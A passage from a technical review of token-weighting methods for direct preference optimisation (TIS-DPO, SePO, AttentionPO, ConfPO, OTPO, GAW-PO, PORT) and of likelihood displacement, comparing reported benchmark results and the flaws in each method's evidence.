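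| Method | LLaMA2-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA2-7B, HH-RLHF | Mistral-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Mistral-7B, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 63.3 |
| PPO | 78.7 | 71.2 | 84.3 | 65.0 |
| KTO | 79.8 | 57.2 | 85.5 | 65.8 |
| TIS-DPO, contrasting prompts | 75.9 | 55.9 | 80.1 | 61.8 |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned pair | 89.6 | 81.4 | 93.6 | 81.4 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained pair | 96.7 | 92.6 | 98.7 | 92.6 |

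With the DPO-trained pair, TIS-DPO beat DPO by 17 to 36 points. A model that refused everything would also do well on this test, but TIS-DPO's helpfulness scores on ordinary instructions were slightly higher than DPO's in all four settings. GPT-4 preferred its answers over DPO's in 79% to 85% of comparisons. The method also helped outside safety. Llama-3-8B trained with it on UltraFeedback, a varied set of instructions and answers, scored 7.3 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, compared with 6.6 when trained with DPO.

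The percentages for the two trained versions on HH-RLHF are identical for both base models. On LLaMA2-7B, the version with contrasting prompts also matches TDPO in every score except the win rates. These matches may be coincidences or copying errors.

Using contrasting prompts brought almost no gain. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model's own style and the text of the datasets. On pairs the model generated itself, 68.3% of this version's answers were safe, compared with 49.8% for DPO.

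Further tests suggest that which tokens get the larger weights matters more than how large the weights are. Halving or doubling all the weights changed the percentage of safe answers by at most 1.5 points. Random weights reduced it to 21%, compared with 74.9% for equal weights. But Liu and colleagues drew the random weights from between −0.5 and 1.5. If they used these numbers directly, a quarter of the tokens had negative weights and were trained in the wrong direction, which is harsher than misjudging their importance.

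They also checked the weights against GPT-4 by asking it to list the words that made a response harmless. On average, the listed words ranked at the 88th percentile of their response by weight with the DPO-trained pair, the 78th with the fine-tuned pair and the 69th with contrasting prompts. Chance would give about the 50th. The safety results follow the same order, so better estimates seem to bring better training. However, GPT-4 is an imperfect standard, because the sample answer in its instructions lists "use" and "any" alongside "unethical".

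### What an estimator trained on whole responses can get wrong

The main objection to this approach is that the models used to estimate token importance are trained in the way its advocates criticise. Both versions that train a pair of models use labels on whole responses, and the more successful one uses DPO itself. If DPO treats important and unimportant tokens alike, it is not obvious how two DPO models can be used to distinguish them.

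One answer is that they learn from many pairs. A neutral word should appear about as often in chosen as in rejected responses, so its upward and downward pushes largely cancel over the dataset. Words of refusal or encouragement appear mainly in one of the two. The agreement with GPT-4 suggests that this works well enough to be useful.

Training on whole responses still affects the weights, however. Liu and colleagues found that the average weight rises with position in long responses, both chosen and rejected. They suggest that models trained on whole-response preferences give stronger signals once they have processed more of the text. A late token may therefore get a large weight because the earlier text already indicates what kind of response it is, not because the token matters. The bias is real but did little damage here, since shrinking the weights by 0.5% per position (which leaves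 a token at position 200 with 37% of its weight) raised the percentage of safe answers only from 96.7% to 97.9%.

An estimator could also pass on errors in the labels. Liu and colleagues tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 20% of the pairs. DPO's score fell by 9.2 points and TIS-DPO's by 3.5. This is reassuring about random errors, which tend to average out, but not about consistent bias. If labellers always favoured longer answers, the estimating models would presumably learn to score padding highly, and the weights would reinforce it.

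TIS-DPO needs about three times as much training as DPO because it trains two models before the final one, but the extra training alone does not explain the gain. On LLaMA2-7B, three passes of DPO over the data gave 79.8% safe answers, compared with 96.7% for TIS-DPO with one pass for each of its three models.

### Selecting tokens with an oracle model

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, reduce the computation by training a single small estimator, which they call the oracle. Their method, SePO, also drops most tokens from the loss. They had GPT-4 assign rewards to individual tokens and found that 35.6% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the reward in chosen responses to general instructions.

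SePO builds its oracle by fine-tuning a small model on chosen responses and then training it further with DPO. A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after DPO to its probability before. SePO keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each chosen response and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected response. The loss gives all kept tokens equal weight and compares their average log-probabilities without a reference model.

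Yang and colleagues tested SePO on five models of 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of an older GPT-4, SePO had the highest win rate for all five models. Its lead over the best rival was only 0.6 to 1.0 points, equivalent to three to five prompts. The consistency across models makes chance a less likely explanation, but SePO's loss also differs from DPO's in ways other than token selection. SimPO is a closer comparison because it also uses average log-probabilities and no reference model. SePO beat it by 0.7 to 2.9 points.

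SePO led in only 40% of the comparisons on mathematics and coding. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on scattered tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning. The critical tokens in wrong solutions might instead suggest that training on selected tokens would work well for these tasks. The reason may be that a correct solution depends on many tokens, even though a single token can ruin it.

Yang and colleagues varied the share of tokens they kept, and one result fits poorly with the dilution argument. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark judged by a language model, LLaMA2-Chat-7B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.4% to 14.8% as the share increased from 10% to 50%, then stayed at about 14.7% as it increased further. If the remaining tokens had seriously diluted the update, adding them back should have lowered the score, so for this model they seem to have been mostly useless rather than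 harmful. On the smallest model, however, keeping 90% instead of 10% of the tokens in rejected responses lowered the score in four of five settings. Lowering the probability of good tokens in bad responses may therefore do more harm than raising the probability of irrelevant tokens in good ones.

The oracle can be much smaller than the model it guides. With a 410-million-parameter oracle, a 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 13.0% on AlpacaEval, about the same as DPO's 12.8%. A 1.4-billion-parameter oracle raised the score to 14.8%. With a 70-million-parameter oracle, the model scored only 5.7%, barely more than its 5.0% before preference training.

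A poorly trained oracle is worse than none. Yang and colleagues had hoped to train it on a modest sample of the pairs, but their main results use all 61,135. When they trained it on less than 40% of them, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLLaMA-Chat ended up worse than it started. The same happened to LLaMA2-Chat below 50% at 7 billion parameters and below 70% at 13 billion. Selection errors therefore affect the final model, and larger models appear to need a more accurate oracle.

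SePO was more robust when the preference data were poor. On HH-RLHF, whose responses Yang and colleagues consider relatively weak, DPO reduced the 13-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard win rate from 12.0% to 10.6%, while SePO raised it to 13.6%.

*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) introduces a later method that avoids the separate oracle. It scores tokens by the difference in log-probability between the model in training and a reference model. The scores still improve with a stronger reference model.

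### Weights from a judge's attention

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives token weights without training an estimator on the preferences. Its method, AttentionPO, prompts the starting model to read both responses and output "A" or "B" for the better one. To produce this verdict, the model's attention mechanism assigns every earlier token a number that determines how much information it contributes. AttentionPO uses the last layer's numbers as token weights.

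Huang and colleagues run the comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and average the results. They then scale the weights so that the average in each response is 1, as in DPO. They set the first token's weight to 1 because language models attend heavily to that token whatever it is. The procedure adds two forward passes per pair, which takes much less computation than training two more models.

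The resulting weights are far more concentrated than those of TIS-DPO. In an average response of a few hundred tokens, the heaviest token counts roughly 30 times as much as it would in DPO. Many of the heaviest tokens are words such as "Yes", "No", "True" and "Negative". These words often decide whether an answer is right, but they may also rank high because the weight in one-word answers is split among few tokens.

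Attention has no sign, so unlike a log-ratio such as the one in TIS-DPO, it shows only that a token influenced the verdict, not whether the token is good or bad. If the judge attends closely to a good passage in the rejected response, AttentionPO suppresses that passage more strongly. The method also does not require the judge's verdict to agree with the label.

In the derivation by Huang and colleagues, a token's weight multiplies both its share of the reward and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They see the larger penalty that comes with a large weight as protection against over-optimising the most important tokens.

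The table compares the method with DPO and SimPO on two versions of Llama-3-8B. All columns except MT-Bench are win rates in percent.

| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model after SFT | DPO | 22.9 | 17.7 | 6.54 | 38.5 |
| | SimPO | 32.3 | 29.1 | 6.13 | 47.0 |
| | AttentionPO | 21.6 | 20.2 | 6.52 | 49.7 |
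| Instruct | DPO | 49.0 | 44.7 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| | SimPO | 56.8 | 47.7 | 6.51 | 54.9 |
| | AttentionPO | 60.8 | 58.3 | 7.19 | 52.1 |

AttentionPO had the best average rank among 13 training methods for both starting models, but its advantage depends on the benchmark. It beat DPO on five of the eight scores and SimPO on five. On Arena-Hard, it was 11 points ahead of DPO with the base model and 2 points behind with the Instruct model.

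The choice of judge matters here too. When Huang and colleagues trained the base model with attention from Instruct, the stronger of the two, its Arena-Hard win rate rose from 49.7% to 58.2%. When they trained Instruct with attention from the base model, its win rate fell from 52.1% to 45.7%, well below DPO's, and it lost its whole advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval. The method is therefore still vulnerable to the estimator's errors, even though it avoids preference training.

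Attention may not be the best way to get importance ratings from a judge model. Researchers disagree about whether attention explains a model's output, and Huang and colleagues do not assume that it does. In another test, they asked Instruct to split each response into parts and rate each part's importance from 1 to 5. Instruct often failed to reproduce the text accurately, which left only about 10,000 of the 60,000 training pairs. After five passes over these pairs, the trained model scored 61.4% on Arena-Hard, 9 points more than with attention, but it scored slightly lower on the other benchmarks. Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with TIS-DPO or SePO, so it is unknown whether a judge's attention can match an estimator trained on the preferences.

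## The case for reading token importance from the model being trained

During preference training, the model produces a probability and an internal representation for every token, and each token's gradient can be derived from the same computation. Some researchers think these signals are enough to identify the tokens that matter. Using them usually takes less computation than training an oracle or a pair of contrasting models, and it removes the risk that a poorly trained estimator spoils the result. But methods based on this idea use the signals in conflicting ways. ConfPO trains only on improbable tokens, while the theory behind PORT gives less weight to tokens with large gradients, which are mostly the improbable ones. OTPO raises the weight of content that the two responses share, while GAW-PO tends to lower it.

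### Training only on improbable tokens

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) starts from surprisal theory, a theory of reading in which less predictable words convey more information. In one example, a model has to sort five numbers in descending order and name the first. The rejected response ends with the wrong number, "1", to which the model gives a low probability. Where the tokeniser splits "22" into two digits, the first digit may be uncertain, but the second is easy to guess and adds little information. Yoon and colleagues also found that improbable tokens tend to have larger gradients, so they use probability as a substitute for gradient size, without extra computation.

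ConfPO takes SimPO's loss, which compares average log-probabilities, and leaves out the probable tokens. The score of a response becomes

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|S|} \sum_{t \in S} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad S = \{t : \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \le \tau\}$$

where $\tau$ is the average token probability in that response and $|S|$ is the number of tokens kept. The kept tokens all have equal weight.

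Suppose the model gives the twelve words of "You said blue. Not quite. Look at the apple in the picture." the probabilities 0.60, 0.50, 0.90, 0.10, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.80. The average is 0.67, so ConfPO trains on the five words below it, which are "You", "said", "Not", "Look" and "in". "Not" begins the correction, but the other four are irrelevant to the preference.

ConfPO's threshold is each response's own average, so it may keep a word of the common prefix in one response and drop the same word in the other. The upward and downward pushes on that word then no longer cancel.

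The selection changes as the model learns. ConfPO kept about 40% of the tokens at the start of training, and by the end it kept 45% on Mistral-7B and 49% on Llama-3-8B.

To check that the improbable tokens carry the preference, Yoon and colleagues trained one model on them alone, one on the probable tokens alone and one on all tokens. Each model learned to score the chosen response above the rejected one on the tokens it trained on. However, training on the probable tokens didn't improve performance on AlpacaEval and sometimes made the model worse, while training on the improbable tokens gave better results than training on all of them. A model can therefore learn to separate the pairs through tokens that don't improve its answers. In SePO, adding more tokens mostly made no difference, but here the extra tokens seem to have done some harm.

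A control with random tokens supports the selection rule by showing that training on fewer tokens is not an advantage in itself. When Yoon and colleagues kept the same share of tokens but chose them at random, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell from SimPO's 27.1% to 23.3% on Mistral-7B and from 27.0% to 24.0% on Llama-3-8B.

The table compares ConfPO with SimPO. Each cell gives the length-adjusted and raw win rates on AlpacaEval, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, all in percent.

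| Starting model | SimPO | ConfPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base after SFT | 27.1 / 23.4 / 13.8 | 28.9 / 26.7 / 16.9 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 37.0 / 37.3 / 21.0 | 39.1 / 38.4 / 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, base after SFT | 27.0 / 25.7 / 21.1 | 28.3 / 32.7 / 23.8 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 48.8 / 44.4 / 32.6 | 49.1 / 45.0 / 32.8 |

ConfPO led on all twelve scores, but its margins varied widely. On the base version of Llama, its raw win rate was 7 points higher than SimPO's. On the Instruct version, the strongest of the four models, it never led by more than 0.6 points.

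The same selection rule also raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 18.1% to 23.3% on the Mistral base model and from 25.4% to 29.4% on the Llama base model. These gains are less certain, because Yoon and colleagues took the DPO models from another group instead of training their own.

Yoon and colleagues also trained models with many different settings and plotted their win rates against their KL divergence from the starting model. At a given divergence, ConfPO generally had a higher win rate than SimPO. This suggests that ConfPO improves the model more for the same amount of change, as the dilution argument would predict. But a single divergence figure doesn't show where the change occurred, so the plot leaves open whether text unrelated to the preference drifted less.

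ConfPO is likely to work better on errors the model makes with low confidence than on those it makes with high confidence. In the autism therapy data, the therapist model wrote many of the rejected responses, so it probably gave phrases such as "That's right" a high probability. ConfPO would then train on the unexpected correction in the chosen response but ignore the mistake in the rejected one.

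### Giving more weight to what both responses contain

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, look for important tokens in the content that the responses share. They argue that if a model answers the same question twice, the parts that address the question will probably appear in both answers, while the digressions will differ. They compare this with majority voting, which takes the most frequent of several sampled answers as the final one. In their example about the capital of France, both responses name Paris, but one adds a remark about art and history and the other a list of writers born there.

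The OTPO method has to recognise content that the two responses share even when the wording differs, so it compares hidden states, the vectors the model uses to represent each token in context. The cost $M_{ij}$ is the distance between the last-layer hidden states of token $i$ in the chosen response and token $j$ in the rejected one.

OTPO then solves an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move mass from one set of points to another. Each chosen token starts with roughly one unit of mass, and each rejected token has room for roughly one unit. The plan $\Gamma_{ij}$ states how much mass moves between each pair of tokens:

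$$\Gamma^* = \arg\min_{\Gamma} \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} M_{ij} + \epsilon_1 \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} \log \Gamma_{ij} + \epsilon_2 \big(\mathrm{KL}(\Gamma \mathbf{1}, \mathbf{1}) + \mathrm{KL}(\Gamma^{\top} \mathbf{1}, \mathbf{1})\big)$$

The first term is the transport cost. The second controls how widely the plan spreads the mass. The last penalizes a token for sending or receiving more or less than one unit. In ordinary optimal transport, every unit has to move. This version is called unbalanced because a token far from everything in the other response can move little mass and incur the penalty instead.

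A token's weight is the total mass it sends or receives, rescaled so that the weights in each response add up to the length of the shorter response. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 60, the average weight is 0.6 in the chosen response and 1 in the rejected one. With $\rho$ again for the change in a token's log-probability, the weighted margin is

$$\Delta_{\text{OTPO}} = \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij}\,(\rho_{w,i} - \rho_{l,j})$$

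after rescaling. The loss thus compares each chosen token mainly with the rejected tokens that resemble it.

This conflicts with difference weighting. In the apple example, "You said blue." and "Look at the apple in the picture" have exact counterparts, so OTPO would probably give them the largest weights. If each of these ten words had a weight of 1.1, only 0.5 would remain for each word of "Not quite" and "That's right". By contrast, TD-DPO gives the words of "That's right" four times the weight of the shared words in the same response.

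Each side has a reason that fits its own data. Lai and colleagues build pairs by editing, so nobody objected to the text that stays unchanged. Li and colleagues mostly use independent samples, in which nearly every word differs and much of the unmatched text is padding or digression, so upweighting the differences would upweight the padding too.

Even with independent samples, however, a token can be relevant to the question without being relevant to the preference. If both responses name Paris, the name cannot explain why one is better. Because the total weight is fixed, any weight on a common prefix, where the upward and downward pushes largely cancel, leaves less for the words that differ. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) also looks for close matches between the responses but draws the opposite conclusion. According to *GAW-PO*, it lowers the weight of matched tokens because DPO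 would push the same content up in one response and down in the other.

Li and colleagues tested OTPO on two Llama Instruct models with 8 and 3 billion parameters. They sampled several answers to each prompt from UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form the preference pair. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval in percent. SamPO and LDDPO are DPO variants that counter length bias. SamPO uses equal numbers of tokens from both responses, while LDDPO reduces the weight of the longer response's excess tokens.

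| Method | 8B, UltraFeedback | 8B, HelpSteer2 | 3B, UltraFeedback | 3B, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.1 | 27.9 | 26.0 | 20.0 |
| SamPO | 52.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 18.6 |
| LDDPO | 52.1 | 28.6 | 26.6 | 20.3 |
| OTPO | 53.4 | 29.6 | 27.0 | 20.5 |

OTPO led in all four settings, but by only 0.2 to 1.2 points over the best of these rivals. On the larger model with UltraFeedback, its answers were 17% shorter than DPO's, and its raw win rate was 47.6%, against 51.5% for DPO. In a separate summarisation test, OTPO beat the next-best method by 8.6 points, but the test counted every summary above a certain length as a loss, which favours methods that produce short texts.

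Two human experts also compared answers from each trained model with those from the starting model on 50 questions. They preferred the OTPO model's answers in 62% and 64% of cases, and the DPO model's in 46% and 50%. This agrees with the automatic results, but the sample is small and the experts' judgements correlated only weakly with each other.

OTPO's gain over DPO comes mostly from giving the two responses equal total weight rather than from matching their tokens, and equalising the totals doesn't require any estimate of token importance. Li and colleagues also trained the larger model with equal weights within each response, rescaled so that both responses had the same total. This alone raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.1% to 52.6%, which is 85% of OTPO's gain. When they kept the transport weights but let each response's total equal its own length, the rate was only 48.5%.

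### Sparing tokens whose suppression would do damage

GAW-PO asks what else changes when training makes a rejected token less probable. Tokens share the model's parameters, so a push on one token also affects others. Let $g_t^-$ be the gradient of a rejected token's log-probability and $g^+$ the gradient of the chosen response's. A small step of size $\epsilon$ that lowers the token's log-probability changes that of the chosen response by about

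$$-\epsilon\, \langle g_t^-, g^+ \rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive and the step also makes the chosen response less probable. Penalising such tokens can therefore contribute to likelihood displacement. GAW-PO gives them smaller weights, so that a correct calculation in a wrong solution, for example, receives less punishment than the error.

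Computing a gradient over all 7 billion parameters for each token would take far too much compute, so GAW-PO attaches a small set of parameters, built from the main components of the model's weight matrices, and measures the gradients there. It uses these parameters only for measurement and never trains them. The later preference training updates the whole model.

The method compares every rejected token with two directions. One is the gradient of the chosen response in the same pair, and the other is the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset. In both, GAW-PO scales up the contribution of confidently predicted tokens, which would otherwise almost vanish next to the surprising ones. This is the reverse of ConfPO's emphasis. The larger of the two dot products determines the weight:

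$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t^-, g_{\text{pair}}^+ \rangle,\ \langle g_t^-, g_{\text{all}}^+ \rangle\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. For the rejected response in the apple example, invented scores might give these weights:

| Token | Score | Score divided by the largest | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| That's | −4 | −1.00 | 0.73 |
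| right | −2 | −0.50 | 0.62 |
| Look | 3 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| picture | 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

The scaled score always lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Even the most harmful token is therefore penalised at least a quarter less than under DPO. The average weight in the experiments was 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the penalty on the rejected response as well as redistributing it across tokens.

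Shared text will usually get less weight than the rest. A word in the common prefix has the same gradient in both responses, so the dot product is likely to be positive. When it is, the rejected copy gets a weight below 0.5 while the chosen copy keeps a weight of 1, so GAW-PO, like TD-DPO, has the net effect of pushing the prefix's probability up.

GAW-PO can give the same token different weights in different contexts, unlike a text comparison. In one rejected answer about chemistry, "acid" received a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong. The marker that opens a code block received a high weight when the prompt had forbidden extra text and a low one when it had not.

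The experiments in *GAW-PO* trained the supervised fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters on about 209,000 preference pairs and tested it on eleven benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning, programming and question answering. GAW-PO had the highest average score, 41.99, compared with 41.02 for DPO and 39.86 before preference training, and was best on eight of the benchmarks. It scored 4.4 points higher than DPO on the reasoning benchmark BBH but 3.5 points lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

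This comparison is seriously flawed because GAW-PO used a learning rate five times DPO's. A second experiment used the higher rate for both methods and varied $\beta$. The two methods performed similarly at larger values of $\beta$, so GAW-PO's small lead in the main comparison may come more from the learning rate than from the token weights.

DPO and GAW-PO diverged sharply at smaller values of $\beta$. DPO did best at about 0.02, then deteriorated as $\beta$ fell, losing almost all its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving and reached its highest average at 0.002. That average, 47.82, also exceeded DPO's best score at any $\beta$. This is much better evidence for GAW-PO than the main comparison.

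Part of this robustness comes from the smaller penalty. With a weight of 0.489 on every rejected token, the model scored 45.73 at a $\beta$ of 0.002. Random weights between 0 and 1 gave 44.46. The choice of tokens therefore added about two points over a uniform reduction. More than half of this advantage came from one programming benchmark, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.4 and uniform weights 62.4. A version of GAW-PO that replaced the dataset-wide average with separate averages for two groups of chosen responses scored 63.0 on that benchmark, while versions with four and eight groups scored about 75.6. So the HumanEval+ result seems sensitive to small changes in the weights, which makes the two-point average advantage less certain.

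GAW-PO does not need a second trained model, but computing its weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run. Later runs on the same data can reuse the weights. The experiments covered only one model family and one preference dataset, and they did not test open-ended conversation, where most other token-weighting methods have their reported gains.

### Learned masks, changing weights and noisy labels

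*SparsePO* (2024) and *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) let the training loss shape the token weights. SparsePO learns masks that reduce or remove individual tokens' contributions to the KL penalty. Se-DPO uses a tiny network to compute each token's weight from the size of its change in log-probability relative to the reference model and the reference model's uncertainty about the next token. It includes uncertainty because changes at uncertain positions are noisier. Zhao and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the ideal weight is proportional to the size of the token's true reward divided by the variance of the noise.

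Unlike methods with fixed weights, Se-DPO updates its token weights at every step after a short warm-up with ordinary DPO. Zhao and colleagues found that only 34% of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were still there at the end. On Llama-3-8B, Se-DPO had a raw win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.8% for DPO and 41.2% for a version that froze the weights after the warm-up. However, that version is a weak stand-in for methods with fixed weights because it froze them after about 4% of training, when the model had learned little. Se-DPO's score on MT-Bench also fell to 6.9, below DPO's 8.2 and the starting model's 7.9. Letting the loss shape the weights also risks favouring the tokens that reduce the loss fastest over those that made people prefer a response.

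TI-DPO also uses gradients, but takes them with respect to the model's input representation of each token. According to *GAW-PO*, the size of these gradients measures how strongly the output depends on a token, but not whether penalising the token would damage the chosen response. TI-DPO combines this measure with a bell-shaped curve over positions, which favours some parts of a response regardless of their content. It can also learn from a third response of intermediate quality.

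*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) keeps the DPO loss unchanged and adds a penalty on tokens in the rejected response whose log-probability has risen unusually far above the reference model's. The penalty grows during training. Ji and Wan describe the method as reducing these tokens' influence, but their formula pushes the tokens' probabilities down harder. When they flipped 20% of the preference labels, TLRS-DPO's AlpacaEval result fell by 2.9%, compared with 8.7% for DPO.

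*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on wrong labels. A wrong label does the most damage through tokens with large gradients, so the paper's theory gives those tokens less weight. ConfPO does the opposite because it treats a large gradient as a sign of useful information. The two views are compatible only if a method can tell reliable preference pairs from unreliable ones, which neither method's signal does directly.

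In practice, PORT ranks all tokens in a batch by probability and compares the tokens at the same position in the two responses. If $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ are their ranks on a scale from 0 to 1, both tokens get the weight

$$w_t = \gamma\, e^{-\rho (F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})}$$

where $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$ are constants. A pair of tokens loses weight when the rejected one is much more probable than the chosen one. In the apple example, that could well be true of "That's" and "Not", so PORT might give its lowest weight to the words that decide the preference. With these constants, though, the weights range only from 1.11 to 2.02, so every token still counts for more than in DPO. Matching by position is also crude, because one extra word near the start of a response shifts everything after it.

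Zhu and colleagues report that, with 30% of the labels flipped, PORT achieves a win rate of 67.6% on LLaMA2-7B, compared with 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for the best competing method, which filters the training data. This comparison includes no other token-weighting methods, so it does not show whether PORT's way of choosing tokens is better than theirs.

The table compares the methods by the signal they use, the response they reweight and the effect on shared text.

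| Method | Signal | Response reweighted | Weight of shared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfPO | Token probability below the response's average | Both | No fixed effect; predictable words drop out |
| OTPO | Distance between hidden states | Both | Gains |
| GAW-PO | Agreement with the gradients of chosen responses | Rejected | Usually loses |
| SparsePO | Masks learned from the loss | Both | No fixed effect |
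| TI-DPO | Size of input gradients, combined with position | Both | No fixed effect |
| Se-DPO | Change from the reference model and its uncertainty | Both | No fixed effect |
| TLRS-DPO | Unusual rise above the reference model | Rejected, through an added penalty | No fixed effect |
| PORT | Difference in probability rank at the same position | Both | No fixed effect |

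## The case for protecting the preferred response instead of reweighting tokens

Token weights redistribute the DPO gradient among tokens, but the loss still depends only on the gap between the two responses. Some researchers see this as the underlying problem, because under any weighting the loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response becomes less likely faster. Most of their remedies either keep up the probability of the chosen response or limit how strongly training pushes down the rejected response.

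Suppose training changes the log-probabilities of a pair as follows.

| Response | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −20 | −24 | −4 |
| Rejected | −22 | −34 | −12 |

The margin has grown from 0 to 8 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.37. Yet the chosen response is now about 55 times less probable. Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses must have become more probable, and the loss for this pair does not depend on which ones.

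### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

Earlier work attributed the fall in the chosen response's likelihood to complications of training, such as limited model capacity or the SFT stage. *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) pointed to pairs that differ in few tokens and analysed the case of a single differing token. On that account, minimal-edit pairs like those used for TD-DPO would be especially risky. The paper's remedy, DPO-Positive, keeps the preference loss and adds a term that discourages a fall in the chosen response's likelihood. Razin and colleagues group it with methods that continue some SFT during preference training.

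Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these complications is necessary by removing nearly all of them. They gave models a statement and had them agree or disagree in one token. After a round of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely were variants such as "yes", which is harmless. These drops also occurred without the SFT round. Gradient dilution cannot explain them, because a one-token response has no irrelevant tokens.

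The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector. Its dot product with the current hidden state is the token's score, which the softmax function turns into a probability. For a pair of single tokens, a DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction

$$W_{w} - W_{l}$$

where $W_w$ and $W_l$ are the output vectors of the chosen and rejected token. Imagine output vectors with only one component, which expresses agreement: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The direction from "Never" to "No" is then +1, towards agreement. A step of size 1 changes the score of "Never" by −2, that of "No" by −1 and that of "Yes" by +1. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, and the model becomes more likely to say "Yes". Real output vectors have many components, and training changes them too, but the same thing can happen whenever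 the two tokens have much in common. What distinguishes "No" from "Never" is a poor guide to what makes "No" the right answer.

For longer responses, the hidden states along the way matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score is high when the two sums point in the same direction and $H_l$ is large. The derivation assumes that training can change each hidden state freely. This is a considerable simplification, so the score needed to be tested.

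Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles and trained a separate model on each group. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, the measure suggested by Pal and colleagues, did not predict the fall. This weakens the claim that near-identical wording causes it, though UltraFeedback probably has few pairs as close as the ones Pal and colleagues analysed.

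The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues generated two answers to each unsafe prompt from each of two chat models, and labelled refusals as preferred over compliant answers. The models already refused fairly often, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, and the researchers ranked them using a reward model. DPO on these pairs cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell similarly. The training was not meant to make the models more helpful, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

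An added SFT term on the chosen responses prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more lowered refusal rates again. Selecting better pairs can therefore help more than protecting the chosen response. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there.

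According to a review passage in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), one earlier analysis went further and concluded that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. It rests on an identity. For responses drawn from the reference model, the average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

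A model that moves away from the reference model must therefore lower the log-probability of the reference model's typical responses on average. After SFT on the chosen responses, those typical responses resemble the chosen ones. But a fall in the chosen responses' log-probability is not inevitable, because the identity averages over all samples from the reference model, while a preference dataset selects the better ones. In the low-CHES groups, the log-probability of chosen responses rose.

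### The squeezing effect

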